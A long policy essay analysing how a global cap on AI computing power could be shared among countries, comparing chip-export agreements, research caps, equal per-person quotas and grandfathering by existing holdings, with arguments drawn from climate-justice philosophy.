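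Belfield combines this project with a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). An international agency would check whether each country properly regulated frontier AI, and members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to countries that did not. The agreement would begin with a chip registry, then add audits and hardware security features, and finally withhold chips from countries outside the agency. Withholding chips would need only a few active participants, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the critical steps in production. Stockpiling would offer limited protection because chips go out of date quickly.

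A country that passed the test could buy as many chips as it could afford and find sellers for, so rich countries would still end up with most of them. Belfield concedes that critics could attack the agreement as they attack the NPT, for allowing only some countries to have a dangerous capability. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might particularly resent it, because they were large chip importers and did not yet have such regulation when Belfield wrote.

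Belfield also expects China to stay outside the inspection agency, at least at first, but notes that the agreement would give it a way to regain access to chips, which the existing export controls do not. The case is weaker on smuggling than it was in 2024, when Belfield could cite assessments that smuggling was relatively small. Epoch AI's median estimate is now that smuggled chips make up about a third of all Chinese compute, so refusing to sell to a country may leave it with far more compute than the agreement intended.

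Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040*, would spread frontier AI more widely. The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Dean and Larsen, published it in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, which allows dozens of firms around the world to catch up with the leaders. Each side could destroy the other's data centres but would lose its own, which is supposed to deter both from breaking the deal.

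Publishing research spreads knowledge directly but chips only indirectly. A new company could copy the best methods and still need enough hardware to use them. Plan A does contain some large numerical limits on compute, as described in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on an online forum. They apply to the chips that run AI models worldwide and depend on how much privacy users have:

- 100,000 H100-equivalents could run models without keeping any record of users' requests.
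- 100 million could do so with only a partial, probabilistic guarantee of privacy.
- 100 billion could run models with no such guarantee.

The first limit is about 0.5% of the world's present stock, and the last is 5,000 times that stock. The limits cover different kinds of use and are not divided into national shares. If many countries wanted part of the small allowance for fully private use, governments would have to find a way to divide it.

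### The dispute over Plan A's decisions

Plan A has no single global regulator. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explains that each country would regulate its own companies, while all countries could verify what was happening. The critique's main objection is that Plan A describes in detail how governments would monitor one another but barely describes how they would settle disagreements about what they saw.

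In the scenario, countries prohibit a practice when most of them consider it unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". For example, in 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators consider this acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten and bargain until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

According to the critique, governments normally make agreements to limit this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has procedures meant to produce different results from a bare contest of power. The need seems greater in Plan A, because both countries would be exposing much of their economies to destruction by a rival. Before accepting that, they would want to know what happens between a disagreement and an attack. The critique suggests that this gap is probably hard to fill.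 Each power would reject a procedure that favoured the other. Two members alone have no way to break a tie, and neither would happily give a third country the deciding vote.

A Plan A author replied in the comments that the group had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had made the right choice. The author said they would welcome a better design for international decisions. They also argued that research transparency and mutual deterrence would improve on the present even if states otherwise had to "muddle through". The critic answered that the lack of structure would make governments reluctant to sign.

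The reply is a reasonable defence of what Plan A would achieve once in force, but it does less to explain why the United States and China would adopt it. This weakness would be more serious if they tried to settle national quotas in the same way. A ban on a training method can apply equally to everyone, but under a global cap one country can get more chips only if another gets fewer. Bargaining power would also depend partly on existing compute, so the largest holders would probably get the largest quotas.

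The two sides came closer on how much China would want a deal. According to the critique, China is unlikely to accept such intrusive inspections when it leads the United States in many other industries and might catch up in AI. The author agreed that this would weaken China's motive, but added that it could strengthen the American one, because a country that is falling behind has more reason to want an agreement. If so, a country's bargaining position could change considerably between the start of negotiations and the signing.

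### Capping research instead of chips

Governments might avoid the question of national shares by limiting how companies use their chips. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed that, starting in January 2027, AI companies use no more than 15% of their compute for capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI models more capable, including training and experiments. In their example, a company makes a somewhat milder cut, from 64% to about 20%, which raises the share of compute that serves customers to 51% and the share for safety and other non-capabilities research to 11%.

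They roughly estimate that the 15% cap would add one year before an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of progress once AI does most AI research. They think a year is too short to prevent disaster and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a forerunner published in August, relied on minimum shares for permitted uses, which the government could adjust as models became more capable.

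A percentage cap on capabilities research is attractive for a treaty because no one would have to give up chips or agree on who deserves them. Under a 15% cap, OpenAI, with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, could use 255,000 of them for this research, while a competitor with 100,000 could use 15,000. The ratio between them would remain 17 to 1, so the cap would preserve unequal holdings much as a training threshold does. Unlike a threshold, it would limit the total research a company does with a given stock of chips, including experiments too small to break a rule about single runs.

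Companies would have an incentive to relabel research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026) note in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that regulators could prevent this by counting everything a company does, but that would remove its freedom to do safety research or serve the public. They therefore exempt some work, but would rather count harmless activities by mistake than miss ones that speed up progress. Companies could also run prohibited work on undeclared chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any restriction on AI research requires outside auditors to check where the compute goes.

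Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks. They admit that their basic auditing method would not withstand determined cheating, but think that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a firm that reported using 15% for research might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

A rule could instead make companies wait some months before using a new model for their own AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags (2026)* rates the compute cap about as good as this delay, or slightly better. It says the two would ideally be combined, because the cap takes effect sooner and the delay's benefits last longer.

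*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), also provides some evidence against cutting capabilities research first. It models a regulator that can take compute for safety research from either customers or capabilities research. In the baseline case, taking it from customers early reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. When the initial risk is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. But the model limits how long the regulator may delay any new capability, so it is probably little help in judging proposals whose main purpose is a long delay.

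Growth in computing power would weaken a percentage cap over time. If a company cut its capabilities research from 64% to 15% of its compute, and its total compute then grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent world rate, it would regain its original amount of research compute in about eighteen months. It would still have less than it would have had without the cap, but a lasting ceiling would require either an ever smaller percentage or a limit on the number of chips. With a limit on chips, governments would again have to decide how many each country could have.

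## Equal shares per person

The simplest way to divide a global cap is by population. A country's quota equals the cap multiplied by that country's share of the world's people:

quota = global cap × (national population ÷ world population)

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. If governments froze compute at 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the world total in May 2026, there would be one H100-equivalent for every 415 people. Each person's share would be about 21 hours a year on one chip.

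### What five countries would receive

The table uses rounded populations for 2026. For present holdings, it applies Epoch AI's national shares to the same total of 20 million.

| Country | Population | Share of world population | Quota (H100-equivalents) | Present holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 350 million | 4.2% | 840,000 | about 14 million |
| China | 1.41 billion | 17.0% | 3.4 million | about 2 million |
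| India | 1.48 billion | 17.8% | 3.6 million | no separate figure |
| Nigeria | 240 million | 2.9% | 580,000 | no separate figure |
| Germany | 84 million | 1.0% | 200,000 | no separate figure |

The United States would have to give up about 94% of its chips, though a treaty could spread the reduction over many years. Its final quota would be less than the computing power at the Colossus 2 site in Memphis and about half of OpenAI's.

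China could add about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Even the highest estimate of the compute on its territory, 15% of the world total, is below its 17% share of world population. India would gain the most. Its quota would match the roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents that all countries outside the United States and China together hold today.

Equal shares per person might barely change how much computing power Germany has. Epoch AI describes Germany's role in AI computing clusters as marginal, but its share of world population is also small. If Germany's share of Europe's chips matches its share of the European Union's population, it already has about 190,000 chips.

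Small countries that host large data centres would exceed their quotas if the treaty counted chips by territory. Malaysia's 36 million people would entitle it to about 87,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than the imagined Johor data centre holds. The United Arab Emirates would get about 28,000, and a one-gigawatt site there, with chips as efficient as those in Memphis, would hold more than forty times that number.

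The quotas depend on the world total, which is uncertain. Stanford HAI's estimate of 17.1 million H100-equivalents gives an American quota of about 720,000. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that some 60 large sites represent 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of deployed compute. This implies a total of 44 million and an American quota of 1.9 million, but the 12 million includes sites still under construction, so the implied total is probably too high. The American cut is 94% whatever the total, as long as the cap equals the present total and the national shares are right.

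Negotiators would also have to decide whether to update the population figures. China's population is shrinking and Nigeria's is growing fast, so China would prefer figures from a fixed year and Nigeria would prefer regular updates.

### The common-resource argument

The case for equal shares comes from climate policy. Applied to compute, it runs as follows:

1. A global cap turns permission to hold compute into a limited resource that humanity owns in common.
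2. No country or company has a prior claim to a larger part of it.
3. Every person counts equally.
4. Each person is therefore entitled to an equal share, and each country should receive the total of its residents' shares.

*Global warming in an unequal world* (Agarwal and Narain, 1991) set out a well-known early version of equal shares per person. It described the claim that developing countries must share the blame for climate change as "environmental colonialism", treated the natural sinks that absorb carbon dioxide and methane as a global commons, and proposed a worldwide system of tradable permits. Agarwal and Narain both worked at the Centre for Science and Environment (CSE) in New Delhi, whose *Equity Primer* calculates an equal share by dividing what the sinks absorb among the world's 1990 population, which gives each person 0.38 tonnes of carbon. The primer rejects shares based on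 past emissions because they would amount to "a freeze in global inequality".

That complaint applies at least as strongly to compute. The United States has one H100-equivalent for every 24 residents. Outside the United States and China, there is one for roughly every 1,800 people.

Supporters of equal emission rights disagree about how to treat past emissions. Caney (2012), in *Just Emissions*, distinguishes those who would ignore them, those who would give heavy past emitters less than an equal share from now on, and those who would let heavy emitters stay above an equal share for a while and then converge. The case for penalising past use is weaker for compute in one respect, because past training runs, unlike past emissions, leave no lasting pollution apart from that of their power supply. But they leave their owners with models, experience and revenue, so a critic could still argue that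 early users have already had more than their share.

### Chips that somebody built and paid for

Unlike the atmosphere, AI chips exist because companies designed, manufactured and bought them, so it seems odd to say that they belong to humanity in common. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the American holdings above an equal share would be worth more than $400 billion, although newer chips provide the same capacity for less.

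A supporter of equal shares can reply that the treaty would divide permissions rather than chips. Coal power stations, like chips, are manufactured and paid for, but owning one doesn't settle how much carbon dioxide its owner may release. Likewise, a company could own its chips and still need permission to run them. If everyone is exposed to the danger from advanced AI, everyone has some claim to a say in how much danger to accept and who may impose it.

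This reply defends the first premise only for a cap meant to limit a shared danger. If governments adopted a cap mainly to save electricity or protect jobs, it would be much less clear why the permissions belonged to the whole world. Compute also has no natural equivalent of carbon sinks. CSE could start from an estimate of how much carbon the oceans and other sinks absorb, but negotiators would have to choose the safe amount of compute themselves, with little evidence to guide them.

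The second premise, that no one has a prior claim to the permissions, is weaker. Owners bought their chips when no limit existed, and taking away permission to use a chip destroys most of its value. This gives them a prior claim, though it supports compensation or a long transition period more clearly than it supports a permanently larger quota. Past investment is the main basis for the rival principle of grandfathering.

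Equal shares of compute would also differ from equal emission rights in that they would not permit everyone to do the same amount of damage. A million chips recommending videos are much less dangerous than a million chips training a new frontier model.

### Why divide compute separately from everything else

Caney accepts that people count equally but denies that this requires equal emission rights. Most egalitarian theories call for equality in people's overall position, whether measured by welfare, resources or opportunities, so someone with fewer emission rights could have more of something else. Calling the atmosphere a commons does not justify equal emission rights either, because there are many other commons, including deep-sea minerals, ocean fish stocks, satellite orbits and the radio spectrum. Equal ownership of the commons would give each person an equal share of their combined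 value, but not of each one.

He also considers an argument from basic needs, but it does not support equal shares because people need different amounts. Some need more heating or electricity for medical equipment, and the energy they need can come from solar panels as well as coal. Compute is similar. A clinic needs a reliable diagnosis, and it may not matter to the patient whether the chips used to produce it are in Lagos or Virginia.

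Societies insist on equality for some goods. The economist James Tobin called this "specific egalitarianism", and Caney borrows the idea. A citizen may not give up a vote in return for money, for example, because equal votes express equal standing. Caney thinks the right to emit greenhouse gases has no such significance and belongs with goods like holidays and restaurant meals.

Compute may be a harder case. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the concern that competence with AI may become critical to economic and national power. A country that accepted money in place of compute might then become richer but lose its ability to resist pressure from countries with more compute. If so, compute would resemble the vote in some ways, but that comparison supports equal shares per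 country at least as well as equal shares per person. An equal share for each of the 193 UN members would be about 104,000 H100-equivalents, half of Germany's per-person quota and a thirty-fourth of India's.

A practical defence of treating one good separately is that governments will never agree on a full theory of global justice. Caney answers that they do not need one, because they could agree on a moral minimum and take it into account when dividing emissions. He adds that isolating emissions can itself cause deadlock, since China and India would not accept limits that ignored their development. According to one account he cites, the ozone negotiations succeeded because governments linked limits on chemicals to substitute technologies, financial aid and the threat of trade restrictions.

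Other philosophers have defended treating emissions separately, arguing that the bad results critics describe either do not follow from it or do not count against it. Their defence may succeed as moral theory, but it does not make a separate deal on compute easier to reach. The United States would lose 94% of its chips under equal shares, and an agreement only on compute could offer it little in return beyond safety.

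### Governments as trustees

The argument is that each person is entitled to an equal share, but the treaty would give each country's quota to its government. Nigeria's government, for example, would receive 580,000 H100-equivalents on behalf of 240 million people, and could use them for public services or surveillance, or let a few companies have them. Its quota would be the same in each case. The formula also wouldn't reduce inequality within the United States, where one company could in principle hold the whole American quota.

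Some supporters of equal emission rights hold that the rights belong to individuals, while others assign them to states. A country's quota is the same size either way, but the choice affects what the country may do with it. If the rights belong to individuals, a government that withholds the benefit from its people has no claim to their shares.

One remedy is to give people something they can use directly. Caney discusses Tobin's example of vouchers, which stop a parent or other trustee from spending a child's resources on something else. A compute treaty could issue every person a voucher for 21 hours a year on an H100, to use through a cloud company, give to a university or pool with others. People would still need reliable internet access, which about a third of the world lacks, according to Dennis and colleagues. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023.

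Caney regards vouchers as a matter of policy design that has no bearing on whether a particular good needs its own principle of justice. That seems right, because vouchers would make equal shares work better for people who already accept equal shares but would give no one else a reason to accept them.

### Power, money and skills

A quota permits a country to hold chips but does not supply them. Filling Nigeria's quota would cost about $18 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. Even if the computers were as efficient as those in Memphis, they would need about 490 megawatts, roughly a tenth of what Nigeria's national grid usually delivers.

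Every country would have the same number of chips per person, so the cost per person would also be the same, about $75, not counting buildings or electricity. That is about 0.1% of average annual income in the United States, but at least 6.5% in the countries the World Bank classified as low-income in 2023, where average income was $1,145 or less.

Cheap electricity would help less than one might expect. In the World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) models trade in computing services among 85 countries. Hardware makes up most of the cost and has a world price, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Problems with finance, regulation or trust can easily cancel the advantage of lower costs. The model concerns exports, and a government building for its own citizens would not have to attract foreign customers. But it would still need loans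 and dependable power contracts, and Lokshin lists the lack of both among the obstacles for developing countries.

Skilled people are also scarce, and many leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. They also warn that a large amount of one resource may be of little use without the others.

Unused quotas would leave the world total far below the cap. If the United States cut to its quota at once, China filled its own, and all other countries stayed at their current levels, the world would hold about 7.8 million H100-equivalents, or 39% of the cap. Unless poorer countries could build quickly or sell their unused quotas, equal shares would for some years cut computing power much more than the treaty appeared to require. People who want AI development to slow sharply might welcome this, but a government that had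 agreed only to a freeze would not.

### Small countries and regional pools

Costa Rica has about 5.2 million people, so its equal share would be about 12,500 H100-equivalents. If Costa Rica used its entire quota at half of peak speed, a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take 2.4 years, and the model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished.

Completing the same run in three months takes about 122,000 H100-equivalents, the combined shares of 51 million people. Only around 30 countries have that many people. The rest could not train a model of this size within three months, even if they stopped every other use of AI.

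Countries with small quotas could still do a lot. Costa Rica could use its quota to complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in roughly four days. It could also adapt existing models to local needs and run them for schools, hospitals and businesses. A small quota would therefore mainly limit countries that want to compete at the frontier, which most countries have never tried to do.

The seven countries of Central America have about 54 million people and would be entitled to a total of 130,000 H100-equivalents. If they pooled their shares, they could complete a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about twelve weeks. Dennis and colleagues compare such pools to CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share equipment that few could afford alone, and note that others have proposed regional compute "banks".

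T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks that advised the G20 governments in 2024, also recommends shared regional infrastructure, because not every country can make large investments in compute. According to its policy brief, poorer countries that invest take money from health care and education for a project that might fail, but they may fall far behind if they don't invest.

If countries that pool their quotas put all their chips in one country, its government could seize the chips or cut off the other members in a dispute. The treaty would also have to let members assign their quotas to the host, since a territorial rule would otherwise count all the pool's chips against the host's quota. If members instead keep their chips at home and link them, training becomes slower and more complicated.

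### More states able to build dangerous systems

The most serious objection to equal shares is that they could give many more governments the means to build dangerous AI. The table shows how many H100-equivalents a country would need to complete a training run in three months at half of peak speed, and which countries could do so by using their entire equal share of a 20 million cap.

| Size of training run | H100-equivalents needed | Population needed | Countries able under equal shares |
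|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 | 540,000 | almost all |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 13,000 | 5.4 million | about 120 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 130,000 | 54 million | just under 30 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.3 million | 540 million | China and India |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 13 million | 5.4 billion | none |

With present holdings, the United States could complete a run of 10²⁹ FLOP in this way, and China could complete one of 10²⁸. Under equal shares, no country acting alone could complete the largest runs, but nearly 30 could complete runs slightly larger than GPT-6 Astra's. Equal shares would be safer than the present distribution if a dangerous system needs 10²⁹ FLOP, but probably much more dangerous if 10²⁷ is enough.

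Nobody knows how much compute a given capability will require, and the amount will change. If better algorithms reduced it tenfold, a system that once took 10²⁸ FLOP to train would take 10²⁷, and the number of countries able to train it would rise from two to nearly 30. Regional groups that pooled their quotas would add to that number.

The number of capable countries matters because a single failure could harm everyone. Suppose each country able to train such a system had a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The annual risk would be about 2% with two such countries and about 25% with 28. The 1% is invented, and real failures would not be independent, but the total risk rises quickly as countries are added, even if each new one is as careful as the present leaders.

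Dennis and colleagues point out that uniform security standards become harder to maintain as more countries take part, and that developers facing more competitors may skip safety tests to release products sooner. They also cite modelling in which sharing technology makes a race more likely, because a country that had been too far behind to compete now has a chance of winning. They accept that the harm from misuse or competition could outweigh all the benefits of sharing.

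The danger might develop slowly, because the shortages of money, electricity and skills that would leave many quotas unused would also keep many countries from training frontier models. A common training threshold could prohibit the dangerous runs regardless of the quotas, although inspectors would have to watch far more places.

In response to worries about misuse, T20 Brasil argues that concentrated supply chains do not prevent harmful uses of AI and make beneficial ones more expensive. It calls on governments to address the military danger through a separate agreement on autonomous weapons. The reply is fair with regard to the current large holders, which have powerful militaries and intelligence agencies. However, it does not address accidents or loss of control, where the number of developers matters even if they all mean well.

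The two groups disagree most directly about controls built into chips. Dennis and colleagues suggest that such controls could make shared hardware safer, but say the technology needs much more research. T20 Brasil opposes remote monitoring and shutdown without international consensus, because these would let foreign governments monitor or disable a country's AI systems. It would accept them by mutual agreement for narrow, high-risk uses. A country that receives chips to become less dependent on the United States or China will not want either government to be able to shut them down.

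### Sharing systems or revenue instead of chips

Countries could share what AI produces and leave most of the hardware where it is. Dennis and colleagues compare three approaches: sharing the resources needed to develop AI, giving people access to finished systems, and distributing the income from AI. They leave open whether any of these should be divided in proportion to population.

The safest way to share advanced capabilities is to give people access to a model that its developer still controls. A company that serves users in Nigeria from its own data centres can refuse dangerous requests and withdraw a faulty system. It cannot reliably do either after releasing a model for anyone to download. Most countries already have access to the leading chatbots, but price remains a barrier. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income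 countries. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, and governments could subsidise use, as donors already do for vaccines.

Existing programmes provide a tiny fraction of the funding that equal shares would require. Nigeria's equal share of chips alone would cost $18 billion. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI technology.

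Money is the most flexible option, because people can spend it on AI or on something they need more. This fits Caney's view that justice concerns a person's whole set of goods. The proposed Windfall Clause would have AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could also tax AI profits to pay for foreign aid, or set up an international fund that owned shares in AI companies and distributed the dividends.

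Such promises have a poor record. The UN has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, exceeded that. OpenAI at first capped investors' returns, with the excess going to a non-profit, but later moved away from the cap. A fund that already owned shares would be more dependable than a yearly donation, since no parliament would have to approve each payment.

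Access is easy to withdraw as well. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that had planned around shared benefits could become more vulnerable if they stopped, and that powerful states could threaten to stop them to extract concessions. T20 Brasil wants every country to be able to build "strong and resilient domestic AI economies", and imported services would not be enough for that. Chips in Nigeria would keep running after a dispute with the United States, at least until they wore out. But this independence would also make it hard for anyone abroad to stop a dangerous project there.

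A smaller guaranteed stock of hardware, combined with access and revenue, might meet much of the demand for independence at less risk. A tenth of Nigeria's equal share, 58,000 H100-equivalents, could train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 in under a day and keep essential services running if foreign companies cut Nigeria off. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than six months, which would give inspectors more time to notice it.

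## Shares based on existing holdings

Grandfathering gives each country a share of a limit in proportion to what it already holds or uses. The formula works like the one for equal shares per person, with chips in place of people:

quota = global cap × (national holdings ÷ world holdings, both at the baseline date)

If governments froze compute at 20 million H100-equivalents, every country would keep what it has. The United States would have about 14 million, China 2 million and all other countries combined just under 4 million. If governments later halved the cap, each country would lose half its chips, and the United States would still have seven times as many as China.

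Most of the arguments about basing shares on existing holdings, or "grandfathering", come from climate policy, where few philosophers favor it. Caney wrote that it "seems perverse", but governments use it anyway. Knight points out in *What is grandfathering?* (2012) that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the EU's carbon market both contain a good deal of it.

### How long past holdings count, and how much

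Grandfathering comes in several forms:

- Permanent shares follow holdings at the baseline date for as long as the treaty lasts.
- Temporary shares start from those holdings, then expire or shrink towards some other division, such as equal shares per person.
- First come, first served has no baseline date. A country gains a claim whenever it takes up part of the resource, until nothing is left.

The last rule would matter if a cap left room for growth. Under a cap of 30 million H100-equivalents, the 10 million still available would go to whoever bought fastest. At the recent growth rate, buyers would take them all in about five months. If the United States kept taking 78% of new compute, it would get nearly 8 million of them.

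Knight also distinguishes three views of how much past use should count. In the strong version, nothing else counts, which would deny poor countries the emissions they need to escape poverty. In the weak version, past use only breaks ties. Knight defends a moderate version, in which past use is one reason among several and other reasons may outweigh it. The Kyoto Protocol was moderate in this sense. Most rich countries had to cut to 92% of their 1990 emissions, but Iceland could go up to 110% and Australia to 108%, and poor countries had no limit.

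### Money spent under the old rules

Companies bought their chips when no law limited how many they could own. A sudden quota would make many of those chips useless to them.

Philosophers discuss this kind of loss as a matter of legitimate expectations. Meyer and Sanklecha (2014), in *How legitimate expectations matter in climate justice*, argue that people in industrial countries have planned their lives around high emissions and would suffer significant harm if they had to stop. By contrast, Meyer and Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *Legitimate Expectations*, would consider departing from an otherwise just division only where disappointing people would undermine their ability to plan, infringe their basic moral rights or burden them heavily.

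The fact that a law permits something today does not guarantee that it always will. Investors can fairly complain about losing money they spent in good faith, but they have a much weaker complaint about losing profits they hoped to make. That supports compensating them or giving them enough time to earn the money back, but not a permanent share, because chips wear out and go out of date. A company that bought chips in 2026 relied on being able to run those chips. A permanent quota would also entitle it to replace them in 2032 and again in 2038, though it has not yet spent anything on the replacements.

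### A claim acquired by use

An argument by the philosopher Luc Bovens could support a longer-lasting arrangement. *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (Bovens 2011) starts from John Locke's account of how people come to own land. Someone may fence off and farm part of an unused common, as long as they leave "enough and as good" for others and take no more than they can use. Once further fencing would harm somebody, the common closes, and those who already farm there keep their plots even though the plots are unequal.

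Bovens applies the same reasoning to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. Early factories used some of it without harming anyone, so their use established a claim. When the capacity began to run out, new claims should have stopped. The EU's national fishing quotas work in roughly this way, since they reflect how much each economy depends on fishing rather than giving every citizen an equal catch.

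Bovens does not think the claim lasts forever. On a crowded boating lake, it seems fair to license the existing boats and make newcomers buy a licence, because the newcomers lose little and can go to other lakes. But a country shut out of industrialisation loses almost everything and is too poor to buy the rights it needs. Bovens therefore holds that owners remain bound to some degree, even after acquiring something, by the requirement to leave "enough and as good" for others. He concludes that emission rights should start unequal and steadily converge.

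Bovens's argument also supports claims only to what people took before the common should have closed, whether or not they knew then that it should. This would matter a lot for compute because most of the stock is new. Suppose the world's compute became dangerous two years before the baseline date. At 2.6-fold annual growth, the stock was then about 3 million H100-equivalents, so use would establish a claim to 3 million of today's 20 million. Governments could divide the other 17 million on different grounds. If the United States also held 70% then, its claim would be about 2.1 million, which is two and a half times what it would get from an equal division per person but only 15% of what it holds now.

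Knight thinks the argument fails at the start. A right to take things from a commons appeals to us because everyone has it, he argues, but people born later find nothing left to take. He also doubts that emitting carbon could in itself entitle anyone to anything. The second objection is weaker against chips, which do useful work and had to be built. The first is about as strong, because a country that could not afford chips in 2024 is in much the same position as someone born too late.

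### Harm to people who depend on the chips

Knight's own defence, in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2013), is that high emitters would find sudden cuts hard to adjust to. Knight imagines two equally rich countries, one emitting 10 tonnes and the other 5, which must cut their combined emissions to 10. Equal shares would halve the first country's emissions and leave the second's unchanged. Knight suggests 6 tonnes and 4 instead, because the high emitter has built its roads, jobs and habits around emitting and would suffer badly from a sudden halving.

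High emitters have to give up many more tonnes to reach the same level, but he does not claim that each tonne is harder for them to give up. It is probably easier, since they tend to have more cheap ways to cut emissions. For that reason he would not let them keep their whole lead. In an example with real countries, Australia would cut by 56% and Germany by 44%, although Australia would still emit twice as much per person.

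The argument works mainly between countries that are about equally rich, because Knight accepts that the needs of poor countries come first. It might justify giving the United States more compute per person than Germany, but does little to justify giving the United States more than Nigeria. The United States also has about 18 times as much compute per person as Germany, a far larger lead than the one in Knight's example. Even with double an equal share, it would have to give up 88% of its chips.

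The harm from a cut depends on what the chips are used for. In Dean and Larsen's example of an AI company, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, and about 21% serves customers. That company could lose more than half its chips and still serve all its customers, though it would fall behind in research. Concern for users and for workers who rely on AI tools therefore supports a share large enough to maintain existing services, which is much smaller than a share based on everything the company owns. Many of those users live abroad, so some of the protected compute would arguably belong in other countries' quotas.

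### What it takes to get incumbents to sign

A treaty without the United States would leave 72% of the world's compute without a limit, and no American government is likely to agree to give up 94% of its chips. Negotiators might therefore have to accept grandfathering whether or not it is fair. Knight calls this the realist justification, and both he and Bovens think it has little moral force. Bovens compares such a concession to a deal with the Mafia, which may be better than a bloodbath but nobody would call just.

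Knight separates this from two kinds of moral argument. The first, which includes Bovens's theory, holds that past use itself creates a right. The second holds that grandfathering serves another value, such as people's welfare. This second kind includes arguments about the harm of adjustment and probably most of the case for protecting investors.

Justice and feasibility support different concessions to existing holders. A Malaysian company that bought chips under the old rules relied on those rules as much as an American company did, so it has the same kind of claim in justice. But it has almost no claim based on feasibility, because Malaysia could not wreck the treaty by refusing to sign. Concessions made for feasibility can also take other forms, such as votes in the treaty's governing body or promises about security. Nor does feasibility clearly favour shares in proportion to holdings,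 because China could also wreck the treaty and is unlikely to accept a permanent 10%. The feasible division is whatever the American and Chinese governments would both accept, which could be far from present holdings.

*Grandfathering* (2019), a review of environmental and resource rules, finds that basing shares on past use can sometimes be the only workable mechanism. But it also finds that users who expect a reward for past use have no reason to cut back before the rules take effect.

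### Chips bought after the warnings

The philosopher Axel Gosseries argues that people deserve no compensation for losing an advantage if they should have seen that it was obviously illegitimate. For example, men could not demand that women compensate them for the end of discrimination at work. For emissions, he argues that high emitters have had no excuse since 1995.

Knight agrees about the men, but replies that some of them lose more than others, and that those who lose less might owe something to those who lose more. He adds that an ordinary driver is not like a slave owner, who every day sees the suffering he causes. Climate damage is remote, prominent people deny it, and individuals mostly can't control what their country does.

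This reply is a stronger defence for the users of AI than for the owners of chips. Five companies own most of the world's compute, and they have lawyers and analysts to warn them about future regulation. Researchers have been publishing draft treaties since 2023, and in September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies made commitments about slowing down. But a researcher's draft is not official notice, and no government has announced a cap. Owning a large data centre is also not obviously wrong in the way that Gosseries's example is.

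Governments could limit claims based on reliance by announcing that chips installed after a cutoff date will not count towards any future share. Meyer and Truccone-Borgogno say that people should hear in advance that their expectations may be disappointed, so that they can avoid the loss. If the world's stock of compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, twelve months after the cutoff holders would have no claim based on reliance to 62% of it. An early cutoff would also reduce the incentive to hoard chips before the baseline.

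### Chips that rivals could not buy

In Locke's story, anyone could have fenced off a plot. But since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, so part of the American lead comes from limiting a rival's access. On Bovens's lake, this would be like one family persuading the boatyard not to sell to its neighbours, then asking for licences in proportion to the boats each family already owns. If China signed a treaty that based shares on present holdings, it would be accepting a lasting American entitlement that came partly from a temporary export restriction.

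An American negotiator could defend US restrictions on chip sales to China by saying that nobody has a duty to sell what they make, but Nvidia wanted to sell and the US government stopped it. A better defense might be that the restrictions served the same purpose as the treaty, which is to limit dangerous AI, though China would reply that they limited only Chinese AI.

Bovens discusses an example from Robert Nozick in which several people own wells and all but one run dry. The last owner may not charge whatever he likes for his water if he has it only by luck, but he has a better case if he looked after his well while the others neglected theirs. American companies can fairly claim credit for designing the best chips and taking the risk of buying them in huge numbers, but not for the part of their lead that comes from the export restrictions.

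Nobody knows how large that part is. The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad give some idea of the unmet demand, though counting them would still leave China's share of compute below its share of world population. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count smuggled chips. Counting them would reward smuggling, but excluding them would cut China's baseline by about a third because of rules it never accepted.

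### Free permits in the EU carbon market

The EU launched its Emissions Trading System in 2005. A factory or power station needs one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and it can sell any it does not use. Governments had to give away at least 95% of allowances in the first phase, up to 2007, and at least 90% in the second, up to 2012. They mostly based these free allocations on past emissions.

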